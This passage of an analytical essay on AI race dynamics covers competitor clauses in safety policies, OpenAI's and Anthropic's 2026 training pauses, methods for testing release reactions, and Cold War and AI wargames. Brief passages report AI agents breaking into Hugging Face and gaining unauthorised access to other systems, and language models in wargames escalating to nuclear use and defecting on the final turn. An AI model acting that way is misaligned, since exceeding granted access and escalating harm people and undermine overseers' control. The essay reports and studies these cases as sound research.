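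OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2025 policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it promised to press the US government to regulate if it did so. Meta counted a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, this rule could exempt two equally dangerous models because the catastrophe could happen with either one, although Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear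 how Meta applies the rule.

The clauses assume that strict safeguards achieve little if a criminal can use a rival's model instead. This argument is weaker for accidents. If each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 percent, so a second careless developer almost doubles the risk. The argument has limits even for deliberate misuse, because a criminal may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may get more help from two models than from one.

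A developer may also misjudge a rival's safeguards, since companies keep many of them secret. Suppose two companies start with safeguards at level 100, and each aims to stay one point above the other but underestimates the other's level by 10 percent. The first estimates the other's level at 90 and drops to 91. The second then estimates the first's level at about 82 and drops to about 83. After two adjustments each, they are at about 76 and 69, and they eventually settle at about 10, though neither intended to be the less careful one. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation should prevent this, if OpenAI can meet it.

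No company appears to have said publicly that it used such a clause to weaken a safeguard. For OpenAI, this is fairly good evidence that it hasn't, because its policy requires an announcement. It is weaker evidence about companies that haven't promised to announce such a change.

A company can also rewrite its policy instead of using an exception. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped its safety measures. Semafor reported that one executive questioned the sense of unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The change looks like a reaction to rivals, though partly to something they had not yet done. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the world could become less safe if it paused while less careful developers carried on, but that this situation "has not yet arisen". McNamara's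 version of the action-reaction hypothesis also included reactions to a build-up that was only a realistic possibility.

Anthropic also makes two commitments in the new policy about models that could replace its whole research staff or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. Under the first, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models if necessary. This resembles the choice in a coordination game, but a single secretive competitor could release Anthropic from the commitment. Under the second, if Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay as needed to contain the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

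### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI soon provided a real case of restraint. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra and was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models.

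Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons. OpenAI's policy had committed it to a pause once a model reached the critical level. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, thought more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI at first. Four days before OpenAI's disclosure, it had maintained that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest safety report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). In the same week as the disclosure, it put its restricted Mythos 5 model into a service that scans business customers' code for flaws (Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026)). On 1 September, Anthropic revealed that it had also paused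 some training, and told Axios that it had wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and make its test environments more secure (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)).

One developer's restraint may have encouraged the other's, but both companies had a more direct reason to pause. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other systems after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection during a test. Each company might have paused even if the other had not existed, and Anthropic may have done so before it knew about OpenAI's pause. Fortune (2026) suggests that the two companies were competing to look attentive to safety because both were preparing to sell shares to the public, which would mean they were reacting to each other's reputation rather than speed.

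It is also hard to say that anyone took advantage of the pause. Anthropic launched updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models around 1 September, but it could have planned them long before. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, only 16 days after disclosing the pause. A two-week interruption would have given rivals little time to exploit it, or to check that it was real before reciprocating.

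### A better test

A researcher could adapt the method used on military budgets. For each developer and each week, let *p* be the probability that it releases a major model. Then estimate

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *f*(*w*) + *bR* + *cS*

where *w* is the number of weeks since the developer's own last release, *R* is 1 if a rival has launched a major model in the past four weeks and 0 otherwise, and *S* measures shared causes, such as deliveries of new chips. The reaction is *b*. If a developer has a 10 percent chance of releasing in an ordinary week, a *b* of 0.46 raises it to 15 percent after a rival's launch.

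The term *f*(*w*) accounts for the developer's own release schedule. Suppose two companies each release a model every 12 weeks, and the second always releases two weeks after the first because it happened to start two weeks later. The second company would seem to be reacting to the first, even though it was only following its own schedule.

Shared causes are harder to deal with. Comparing companies only within the same week, as economists often do, hardly works here because a launch affects every developer except the one that made it, and that one is unlikely to release another major model so soon. A better approach would be to compare rivals that a launch threatens to different degrees. In the three days around Kimi K3's release, for example, shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI fell by 35 percent, while futures linked to Anthropic fell by 2 percent. If developers react to competition,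 Zhipu should have hurried its releases more than Anthropic did. These price changes are only a rough guide to the threat because, as Taboga notes, other news moved markets on the same days, including a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran.

The researcher should then repeat the analysis with placebo dates, moving the rivals' launches to random weeks in the same season. If many sets of placebo dates produce a *b* as large as the real dates do, the apparent reaction is probably a coincidence. Looking at the weeks before each launch would also help. An increase in releases during those weeks could mean that developers anticipate each other, as in Qi's model, or that something else is affecting them all.

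The most informative events would be launches or withdrawals that rivals did not foresee and that were unrelated to their own plans. The launch of DeepSeek's R1 may have been one. GovAI reports another possible case, in which US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. If competitors postponed their next releases after a strong rival product was withdrawn, that would be better evidence of a reaction than another November with many releases.

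Even a good test might need more data than exist. A researcher would need about 680 weeks of observations after a rival's launch, and as many without one, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent in a developer's weekly probability of a release. Collecting that much data from four developers would take more than six years. A rise from 10 to 30 percent would be detectable in about seven months, so a test could soon rule out a very strong reaction but not a moderate one.

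Each model's quality also needs to be measured independently, because companies can revise their own figures. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several benchmark results in its Astra announcement after publishing it, in some cases raising Astra's scores or lowering those of Anthropic's models.

### When the best models stay inside the company

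All this assumes that releases show how fast a developer is moving, which is becoming less true. Companies have offered some models, including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected users, and they use others internally before anyone outside can.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March and plans to release it in June, but releases it in April because a rival has just launched a competing product. The release comes two months early, although the developer's research has not sped up. The public may still face more danger, since the developer has lost two months in which it could have tested the model. A developer alarmed by a rival's progress could also double its research effort and keep the results to itself, in which case its release dates would not reveal the reaction.

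Race models are mostly about the speed of research, so a proper test would need the dates when developers started and finished training each model and began using it internally. Outside evaluators with access to company records could collect these dates and publish them after a delay. If a rival's launch moved only the release dates, the developers would be competing for customers with models they already had. If it also led them to start training runs earlier or put more computing power into them, they would be racing in the sense that Gan or Fudenberg and Koh mean.

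## Wargames as a complement to formal models

Release dates and training records can show how developers react to ordinary competition, but not what they or their governments would do in a crisis that has never happened. Planners had the same problem with nuclear war. One answer was the political-military wargame, in which people play governments or other organisations in an invented crisis. Unlike participants in the experiments with fixed payoffs, the players usually think up their own moves, and referees judge the consequences.

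### How a session runs

In GBH's *Interview with Thomas Schelling, 1986*, Schelling described the games he took part in during the early 1960s, mostly with American officials and officers. The players first received a story that led up to a drastic decision they had to make. They worked in separate red and blue teams, while a control team monitored both and fed them news, some of it false.

In an earlier RAND game that became the model for many others, each team sent its moves secretly to referees, who decided the consequences and how much the other side would learn. A group called Nature added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. After a game, the teams usually meet to explain their decisions, and each can learn how the other understood its moves.

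### RAND's two Cold War Games

RAND's mathematicians built the first of these games in 1954, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). The players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and could see one another's boards. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, compared a player to an "analogue computer" that turns stimuli into decisions, and hoped such games could predict the consequences of an American strategy. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player representing the Middle East then occupied both.

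RAND's social scientists thought the design was ridiculous because it ignored culture, psychology and politics. Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and two colleagues designed a rival game, which RAND staff played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The players were experts on the countries they represented, and could do anything the referees did not rule unreasonable. The last round occupied 13 people, including three senior diplomats, almost full-time for a month. Nobody used nuclear weapons in any round. One of the social scientists recalled that people who had called for bold policies became as cautious in the game as the governments they had criticised.

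*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to the second game's realism, which made players feel responsible for what they did. The first game's rules may also explain it. Its designers fixed the damage from a hydrogen bomb in advance. A country that had not yet been hit that year could destroy half the capital and 30 percent of the population of a fresh target. If the attacker had already been hit, the figures fell to 30 and 15 percent. (A third, higher level of damage did not depend on who struck first.) These rules rewarded striking first, so a player could have chosen to use the bomb after careful thought.

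Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, named three uses for their method: teaching, testing a strategy before it is tried in the real world, and finding problems that need more research. But Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, told the US Army War College that "eyebrows are still raised at the notion of grown men playing such games".

### What Schelling was looking for

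However rigorous or imaginative a person is, Schelling wrote, they cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020)). He thought games could help where analysis could not, because a second team may make a move that the first had never considered.

Games can also reveal misunderstandings. In 1964 Schelling debated the method with two RAND colleagues, Robert Levine and William Jones, in an exchange described in A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). He compared a government's signal to a face hidden in a drawing. The person who drew it can't tell how hard the face is to see, and has to show the picture to somebody else to find out. In the same way, only a team that did not hear the planning can show whether a warning is as obvious as its senders think.

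One of the games brought together French, British, German and American players to test a new procedure, in which the allies had agreed in advance what to do in stages one, two and three of a crisis. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that the procedure's main effect had been to change the argument from what to do next to which stage they were in. A red line at AI research without human help could similarly change the argument to whether the line had been crossed.

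The games also contradicted what Schelling had expected. He told GBH that the first one he joined was meant to study the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers, on the assumption that a war in Europe would quickly turn nuclear. Over many games, almost nothing happened at the headquarters. The control team's attempts to provoke the players with misinformation rarely worked. Schelling thought that senior officials were too cautious to be reckless even in a game, and that they expected the Soviets to be cautious too. That expectation weakens the evidence, because Americans were playing the Soviets.

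Some games anticipated real events. War on the Rocks reports that a 1962 game about Vietnam led to the conclusion that American troops, once sent, "will be there for some time". The red team explained that it had aimed to win even if that took years, while the blue team seemed to be trying not to lose. This explanation is useful for understanding how the two sides' goals differed, but one success is weak evidence of how often such games are right.

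### Pauly's study of officials

The most systematic evidence from these games is in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018), which examines the records of 26 American wargames held between 1958 and 1972. Many of the players were senior officials or officers, including McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of the games, both times when American troops faced serious defeat.

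Pauly also looked at the reasons players gave for holding back. Fear of retaliation or escalation appears in 12 games, doubts about the weapons' military usefulness in nine, and concern for reputation in eight. Ethical arguments appear in only two or three. In one game, DETEX, players saw no good use for small nuclear weapons even though the designers had made them as attractive and safe to use as possible.

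Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable and notes that most published scenario descriptions are only a few words long. One scenario is described only as a "Poland crisis", and if NATO had no reason to fight over Poland in that game, its restraint is not surprising.

The players took the games seriously even though they knew nobody would die. In a survey of 77 participants in similar games at MIT, 65 percent reported "extreme" or "intense" emotional involvement. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Pentagon official who had played Schelling's games remarked on how realistic they had been. But people who are absorbed in a game can still behave differently when the danger is real.

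The 26 games were not a random sample of crises, since their designers chose scenarios they wanted to study. Even if they had been, two uses would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 25 percent. A modeller therefore couldn't use two in 26 as the probability of nuclear war in a crisis. The finding about reasons is more useful, because it suggests that a model of such a crisis should include reputation as well as the fear of retaliation.

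Pauly also found that officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. This matters for AI wargames, whose players are often students.

### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about a race to build radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It grew out of free-form sessions that began in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) presents an early version as a way to explore plausible futures, find critical decisions and educate people.

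Usually two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among technologies. Teams don't see each other's choices until a facilitator resolves all the moves together, and even then a team can keep some of its moves secret. If a team builds the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

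*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Of the other 38, half were for courses or student groups, seven for think tanks or other non-profits, and four for AI companies. At least 39 of the 43 games included players who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance.

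Several patterns recurred:

- Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally.
- Teams stole one another's AI models or research secrets in nearly every game.
- Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn.
- Companies usually sided with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.
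- Last-minute agreements between the states often collapsed when one side broke them.

The evidence for these patterns is thin. The facilitators completed a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, so many of the findings rest on the memories of three people who had all helped design the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators pushed the story in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to.

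Some of the patterns also come from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments struggled to keep up is partly built into the game. The collapse of agreements is more informative, because players could have kept them. But this evidence is also limited, because a student who breaks a treaty near the end of an afternoon's game doesn't have to live with the consequences.

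### Language models as players

Language models have become popular substitutes for human players in wargames because researchers can rarely persuade the same officials to play a game twenty times, while they can run a model from exactly the same starting point as often as they like.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models released in 2025 play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

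| Model | At least the level of tactical nuclear use | At least a threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent | 64 percent | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent | 36 percent | 14 percent |

The scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above the use of smaller weapons, so the first column may include games in which a model only made threats. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. Both of its cases happened because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

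None of the models in Payne's games chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Pauly's officials were far more cautious. But the scenarios also differed, and all of Payne's games ended with a winner, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the players.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with a deadline. In one game it mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had often failed to carry out its threats. This resembles defection in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the players know which round is last. However, only some scenarios had deadlines, so the effect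 of a deadline is hard to separate from the effects of the scenario's other features.

Results also depend on the model and the scenario. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which five models each played eight countries through a 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation and arms races, with no predictable pattern. The paper also describes a study in which a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes in the scenario affected the models significantly.

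These studies are directly relevant if governments take advice from such models, which defence ministries are already exploring, according to Payne. They are much weaker evidence about human leaders.

### From a game to a model

One idea from *Intelligence Rising* shows how a wargame can improve a formal model. Its facilitators came to think that a good outcome often required an agreement guaranteeing that both democratic and non-democratic states would keep their autonomy, whoever built the most advanced AI first. Most race models don't include such an agreement, but the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman can represent it as lower enmity, because losing the race would be less bad. In the two-team example with public capabilities, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk of disaster from 42 to 23 percent. Neither the game nor the model can show how much a real guarantee would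 reduce enmity, or whether a rival would believe it.

Wargames can also show that a model has the wrong players. In one example from *Intelligence Rising*, the US government and Microsoft together hack a secret project at the Chinese company Tencent. A model of a race only between firms, or only between states, leaves out that alliance.

A wargame can't supply probabilities. Levine warned in 1964 that players might mistake a plausible scenario for a probable one, and that readers might mistake a game's result for a confirmed conclusion about policy (summarised in A Horse of Peas). The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* may have made the first mistake. They write that running the games made them significantly more worried about a war over AI, but they had helped write the rules under which wars broke out in the games.

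More sessions would help only up to a point. For example, if an early inspection treaty raised the share of games that ended in cooperation from 30 to 50 percent, a researcher would need about 186 games, half with the treaty and half without, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than four times as many as the three facilitators ran in almost four years. Language models could play that many far more quickly, but the result would describe how those models play under one set of rules.

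## Which criticisms of Cold War models also hit AI race models

The designers of *Intelligence Rising* built some of their findings into its rules, and critics of Cold War strategists made much the same complaint. Zagare (2017) notes in *Explaining the Long Peace* that the backlash against game theory in strategy came from leading game theorists, including Oskar Morgenstern and Anatol Rapoport, as well as from traditional scholars who disliked treating war as a "game".

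### Players who do not think ahead

Richardson admitted that nobody in his model stops to think. This criticism doesn't apply to game models, because their players choose, and it applies only partly to evolutionary models. In Han and colleagues' evolutionary model, developers copy whoever earns more, so they respond to payoffs but never plan.

However, players can reach a Nash equilibrium without any foresight. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might get there by cutting safety gradually, in response to each other's cuts. Suppose that two teams start out completely safe and know nothing about anyone's capability, and that enmity and μ are both 1. They take turns choosing the level of safety that is best for them given the other's current level. The first team cuts its safety to 82 percent and the second responds with 70. The next two moves are 62 and 57, and both teams approach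 50.

The first cut raises that team's expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54, but by the end each team expects only 0.25. A team that foresaw the whole sequence might not have started it. Richardson's warning therefore still applies to one-shot models, even though their players maximise a payoff. It applies much less to Fudenberg and Koh's model or to RAND's repeated game, where players consider their rivals' responses before moving.

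### Many people behind one player

Graham Allison made the best-known case against treating a government as one person. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) describes a government as a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors. One of his examples was the Soviet missile defence system. President Johnson found it paradoxical that the Soviets were building it while relations with the United States were improving, but this is paradoxical only if a single mind chose both policies.

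Allison compared foreign policy to a chess game watched on a screen. An observer would assume that one person was moving the pieces to win. But the moves might come from several organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or from players who bargain over every move. The player who controls a rook, for example, might let a knight be captured because this leaves the rook as the king's main guard.

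Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, criticized deterrence theorists for generally assuming that the people who start conflicts are rational, willing to gamble for gains, free of domestic constraints, and able to tell whether they are the challenger or the defender. They argued that case studies contradicted all of these assumptions, and called the theories accounts of "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments". One of their examples is Egypt's war minister, who estimated in May 1967 that his forces could handle the US Sixth Fleet if it intervened for Israel.

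AI race models usually share Cold War models' assumptions about rationality and domestic constraints. They rarely need the assumption about challengers and defenders, except in arguments about sabotage such as MAIM. Their assumptions about motives are also more realistic, since the developers in them often race because they fear coming second, and Lebow and Stein found that leaders who gamble for gains are fairly uncommon.

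Christopher Achen and Snidal, in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, had argued that earlier case studies, including some by Lebow and Stein, were too biased to test the theory. Lebow and Stein's article, in the same journal issue, was partly a reply. Suppose deterrence prevents 90 of 100 possible attacks. A historian who studies mainly the ten that happened will conclude that deterrence nearly always fails. The cases are also hard to classify. Of the scholars Achen and Snidal discuss, one counted the 1958 crisis over the Chinese island of Quemoy as a success for deterrence, two counted it as a failure, and Lebow left it out. It would be about as hard to decide whether OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was a success or failure of restraint.

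Achen and Snidal also argued that leaders need not calculate, as long as they behave as if they did. But this defence requires behaviour that fits one consistent set of preferences, and a divided organisation may not behave that way.

AI laboratories are divided internally. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who describe debates over whether to release the most powerful models, keep them for internal use or stop training new ones. Some insiders think researchers can learn to control such models, while others aren't convinced. Several employees said executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were.

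Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory has three equally large groups with these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who want revenue | Release | Internal use | Stop training |
| Those who fear misuse by the public | Internal use | Stop training | Release |
| Those who fear the model itself | Stop training | Release | Internal use |

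The last group prefers release to internal use because outsiders could at least examine the model. Two of the three groups prefer release to internal use, two prefer internal use to stopping, and two prefer stopping to release. Because these majority preferences form a cycle, the result of a series of votes would depend on their order, and no payoffs could represent this laboratory as a single player.

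Companies don't decide by majority vote, and a chief executive can impose one ranking, so a company probably behaves more like a single player than a government does. The article by Mills may also exaggerate the divisions, since journalists hear more about disputes than about agreement. The single-player assumption is least realistic in RAND's model, where one player stands for a whole country. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, but also describe several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers.

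The assumption that a state or laboratory acts as a single player is easier to refute than to replace. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of Allison's alternatives to it and concluded that these alternatives needed substantial reformulation. A modeller could start more modestly by giving a laboratory's executives and researchers separate payoffs and letting the researchers resign.

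### Hostility as an assumption

In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Rapoport argued that strategists found conflict because they had assumed it. According to a 1970 review in The New York Review of Books, he accused them of treating international politics as a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. He also suspected that the theory's apparent neutrality concealed moral assumptions.

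The zero-sum charge was unfair to many strategists. Philip Green, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an equally hostile 1964 article, acknowledged that all the writers in the field agreed war was not zero-sum. He objected instead that "assumptions are personal opinions too" until somebody gives a reason to accept them. He thought the strategists' analyses gave a logical form to policies they had already chosen, without showing that the policies were right.

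A model can tacitly assume goodwill between the players as well as hostility. Schelling found that people who could not communicate often agreed on how to divide a sum of money. Green objected that these people, unlike nuclear rivals, shared a culture and had no quarrel with each other. The psychologist Morton Deutsch ran similar experiments in which he made the participants feel something like real hostility, and he reached tentative conclusions opposite to Schelling's.

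Abraham and colleagues call their model of the AGI race "mathematically neutral". The algebra is neutral, but the assumption that exactly one country develops AGI favours conflict. In the earlier example, where first place is worth 10 and second place 2, the two countries' payoffs always add up to 12 before counting the danger, so whatever one gains by accelerating, the other loses. Rapoport's charge therefore applies to this part of the model, where the countries' only shared interest is avoiding the danger.

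The table shows how other assumptions change the example in which the danger, *c*, is 1.

| Assumption | Gain from accelerating if the rival holds back | Gain from accelerating if the rival accelerates | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6 | 1.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Half the time, both countries reach AGI together and do equally well | −0.2 | 0.8 | Coordination game |
| Each country values its rival's payoff a quarter as much as its own | −0.05 | 1.2 | Coordination game |
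| First place is worth 5 and second place 7 | −1.4 | −0.4 | Neither country accelerates |

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that an advantage for the second country would change the game. They also assume that the loser benefits from adopting the winner's AGI, which many supporters of racing would consider too optimistic. If coming second meant being conquered, the payoff for coming second would be negative and the incentive to race much stronger.

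Armstrong and colleagues also assume enmity in their 2013 model, giving every team the same level of it toward every other. They exclude teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. If enmity is zero and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses complete safety. The model can therefore be used to calculate how much danger follows if developers are hostile, but it isn't evidence that they are.

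Modellers who treat hostility as a number can at least ask what would happen if it fell. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. But their model keeps it fixed during the race, while people often change their attitude as they play. In Rapoport's experiments with a prisoner's dilemma repeated 300 times, more than half of the pairs of men had settled into cooperation by the end. When one player kept cooperating despite losing money, the other switched to cooperating about 29 percent of the time, according to figures in The New York Review of Books.

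The moral assumption that Rapoport suspected is easier to find in AI models than the hostile one. He wrote that "one cannot play chess if one becomes aware of the pieces as living souls". Most AI race models give payoffs only to the racers. In RAND's game, for example, a disaster lowers the payoffs of two countries by *c* each, and the game doesn't count harm to the rest of the world. This omission matters a great deal when someone uses the racers' payoffs to decide which policy is best, though it doesn't make a prediction of the racers' behaviour wrong.

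### Numbers that look like knowledge

Patrick Blackett, a physicist who had organised British operational research during the Second World War, wrote in 1961 that game theory's influence had been almost entirely harmful. He argued that if it worked, investors and card players would have adopted it. That argument is weaker now that professional poker players train with software that approximates Nash equilibria. But poker's rules and payoffs are known exactly, unlike those of a war or an AI race.

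Hedley Bull complained in 1966 about a fetish for measurement in the study of international politics. He was more sympathetic to the strategists than Blackett was. In *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968), he dismissed some attacks on the strategists as too scurrilous to deserve a reply but thought others raised important issues.

The clearest target was Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who estimated how well the United States could survive a nuclear war. Green pointed out that Kahn expected a "likely" attack to kill between 2 million and 90 million people, with no apparent principle behind his choice of figures. Kahn also admitted that he and his colleagues had not looked at how the effects they studied would interact. Green worried that readers would give a conclusion more weight because somebody had calculated it.

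Quoting a single risk figure from an AI race model carries the same danger of making guesses look like a finding. In the 2013 model's two-team example with public capabilities, setting enmity to 1 and μ to 2 gives a 42 percent risk of disaster. But nobody has measured either parameter. If enmity can range from 0.5 to 1 and μ from 1 to 3, the risk ranges from 16 to 67 percent.

Gan's fall from 75 to 6 percent under a common rule can mislead in the same way. Quoting only those two figures suggests that a researcher estimated both, but the 75 percent was only an illustrative input.

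Gan's work is still more defensible than Kahn's. Anyone can rerun the model with other inputs, and Gan reports what happens if the risk at full speed is 25 percent. Gan also analyses how the main forces in the model interact, which Kahn did not do.

Critics of false precision also need to offer an alternative. An official who calls a risk "acceptable" has judged its size, but nobody can check that judgment or calculate what would change it. The harm comes less from the number itself than from quoting it without its range and assumptions.

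### Can a model feed the race it describes?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talking about AI as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it could make cooperation harder and encourage countries to hurry. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the models well, and Armstrong and colleagues had thanked him for discussing their model.

RAND's game shows how this could happen. When *c* is 2, a country holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 percent likely to do the same. Suppose a government is 85 percent confident that its rival will hold back, then reads that an AI race is inevitable and becomes only 75 percent confident. It now accelerates, although neither the technology nor its rival has changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, reading this would make no difference, because the government would have accelerated anyway. So race rhetoric does the most harm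 when countries would otherwise hold back but a small loss of confidence is enough to make them accelerate.

A model can also have the opposite effect. If it leads both governments to believe that the danger is 3 instead of 2, the confidence they need falls from 80 to 53 percent.

Race rhetoric has reached policymakers. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2024 report in which a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* has reportedly been influential in Washington. OpenAI has used competition with China to argue against some regulations, including copyright rules.

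Evidence that formal models shaped these decisions is much harder to find. Nobody appears to have shown that a government or laboratory sped up because of a model. Aschenbrenner's case for racing is a verbal argument about military power, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to oppose regulation whether or not anyone publishes a model. An internal memo that cited a model and led to a change of plan would be better evidence.

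The vocabulary of the models may matter more than the models themselves, and it is used both by people who want to slow AI development and by people who want to accelerate it. Axios used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why AI employees wanted the government to help them slow down. Abraham and colleagues at RAND conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until coordination mechanisms exist. They mean this as an argument for building such mechanisms, but a hawkish reader could take it as a reason to accelerate in the meantime.

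Green thought that Schelling first offered his examples as possible ways of making the world safer, but in later work presented them as the best ways and treated alternatives such as complete disarmament with disdain. Analysts could easily make a similar shift with AI, because a table with only two options, racing and restraint, leaves out everything else a country could do.

### Is it an arms race at all?

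Paul Scharre rejected the "arms race" label for military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an article from the think tank Center for a New American Security. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, not a weapon like a missile or a tank. Countries were competing to adopt it, he argued, but their competition did not meet the traditional definition of an arms race.

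Scharre did not find this reassuring. His example is the industrial revolution, which was not an arms race but changed the military balance more than most arms races have. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. He also warned that countries that believed they were in a race might cut back on testing and deploy unsafe systems. This trade-off between safety and speed is the main mechanism of the AI race models, so the mechanism does not depend on calling the competition an arms race.

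The objection has weakened since 2021. Some AI models can now attack computer systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Companies restrict access to their most capable cyber models, and US export controls have led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A technology that governments control in this way is at least partly a weapon. Political goals have changed too. The documents that *Against racing to AGI* cites treat AGI as something to reach before China does.

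But much of the evidence still fits commercial competition better. Companies do most of the racing, and they would want better models even if no foreign rival existed. *Against racing to AGI* defines racing to AGI as acting mainly to get there before others, which excludes a company that hurries mainly because its customers are waiting.

The same paper argues that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a race for national income. By that standard, the word "race" fits most AI models better than it fit Richardson's, although "arms" fits them less well. For models of competing firms, such as Gan's, "patent race with accidents" would be more accurate than "arms race".

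### Accidents, sales and a missing history

AI race models avoid some of the older criticisms because they describe a different danger. Cold War strategists mostly studied deliberate attacks, so their calculations depended on what an enemy wanted and whether it would believe a threat. In most AI race models, the main danger is an accident. A developer doesn't need to know whether its rival is aggressive to see that an unsafe AI system could harm them both. A model that includes sabotage or preemptive strikes, as Root's does, loses this advantage because the players must again judge each other's intentions.

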